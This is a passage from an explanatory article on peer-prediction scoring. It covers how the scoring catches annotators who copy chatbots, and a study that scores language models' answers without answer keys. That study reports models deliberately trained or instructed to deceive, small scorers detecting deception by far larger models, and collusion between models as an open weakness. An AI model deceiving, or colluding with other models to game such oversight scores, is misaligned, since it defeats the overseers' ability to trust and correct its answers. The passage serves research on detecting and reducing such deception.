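The new score helped only slightly with the comments but a lot with the preferences. The older methods also had some very bad results that the averages don't show. In the worst tenth of the mixtures tried on the preference data, correlated agreement was right 43% of the time or less, so it rated the cheats above the real annotators more often than not. The equivalent figure for the new score was 77%. The older methods worked well when few people copied a chatbot, and the Dawid–Skene model was often better when all the cheats guessed or favoured the common answer.

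The score isn't accurate enough to decide one person's pay. At 85%, a cheat outscores a real annotator in roughly one comparison in seven, and some real annotators scored below the average cheat. A few of them may have been cheating already, because the researchers had to treat everyone in the original data as honest. The score is safer for measuring a whole dataset's reliability, or as a reason to check someone's work with golden questions.

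The five models are also much weaker than those available in October 2026, which makes the test easier in one respect, because the method relies on people knowing something that the model doesn't. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if models become far better than people at a task, what remains after removing the model's answer may be mostly shared human error, which the score would then reward. This is a danger for factual questions, but less so for questions of taste, where the requester still wants people's own preferences, however capable the model is.

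### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction can also score language models' own answers, with no annotators at all. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, presented this idea at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Several models answer a question, and a separate scoring model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the scorer has just read earns

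log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

An answer earns log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 points if reading it raises the estimated probability of another model's answer from 10% to 30%. The reasoning is that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones much more than they help predict it, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

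The researchers tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. With a seven-billion-parameter scorer, three versions of Llama 3.1 earned higher scores the larger they were, up to the 405-billion-parameter version.

The training experiment began with an eight-billion-parameter model that had been made less truthful by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. A scorer with only 135 million parameters rated answers from four copies of Llama 3.1, one of them instructed to deceive. The damaged model was then trained with DPO to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

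Direct judges did particularly badly when they were much weaker than the models they judged, and were worse than random guessing at identifying deception by models five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and its resistance to deception grew as the gap widened. It took 20 to 80 hours of processor time for the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

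Shared shortcuts remain a problem for this method too. Under the theorem behind it, honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward when all the models hold the same prior beliefs, but the main analysis concerns one model deceiving on its own. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs more research, and they have only initial results on it. In the training experiment, only one of the four copies was instructed to deceive, so most of the answers used for comparison came from models that were trying to be right.

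The experiments support the third premise, that a score can detect quality without an answer key, but they don't show how human annotators would respond to one. The researchers chose which answers to reinforce, and the training algorithm changed the models' parameters to match, so the models never had to decide whether honesty was worth the effort. A human annotator has to understand the payment, or at least trust it, and then weigh it against the effort of reading and the other work they could be doing.
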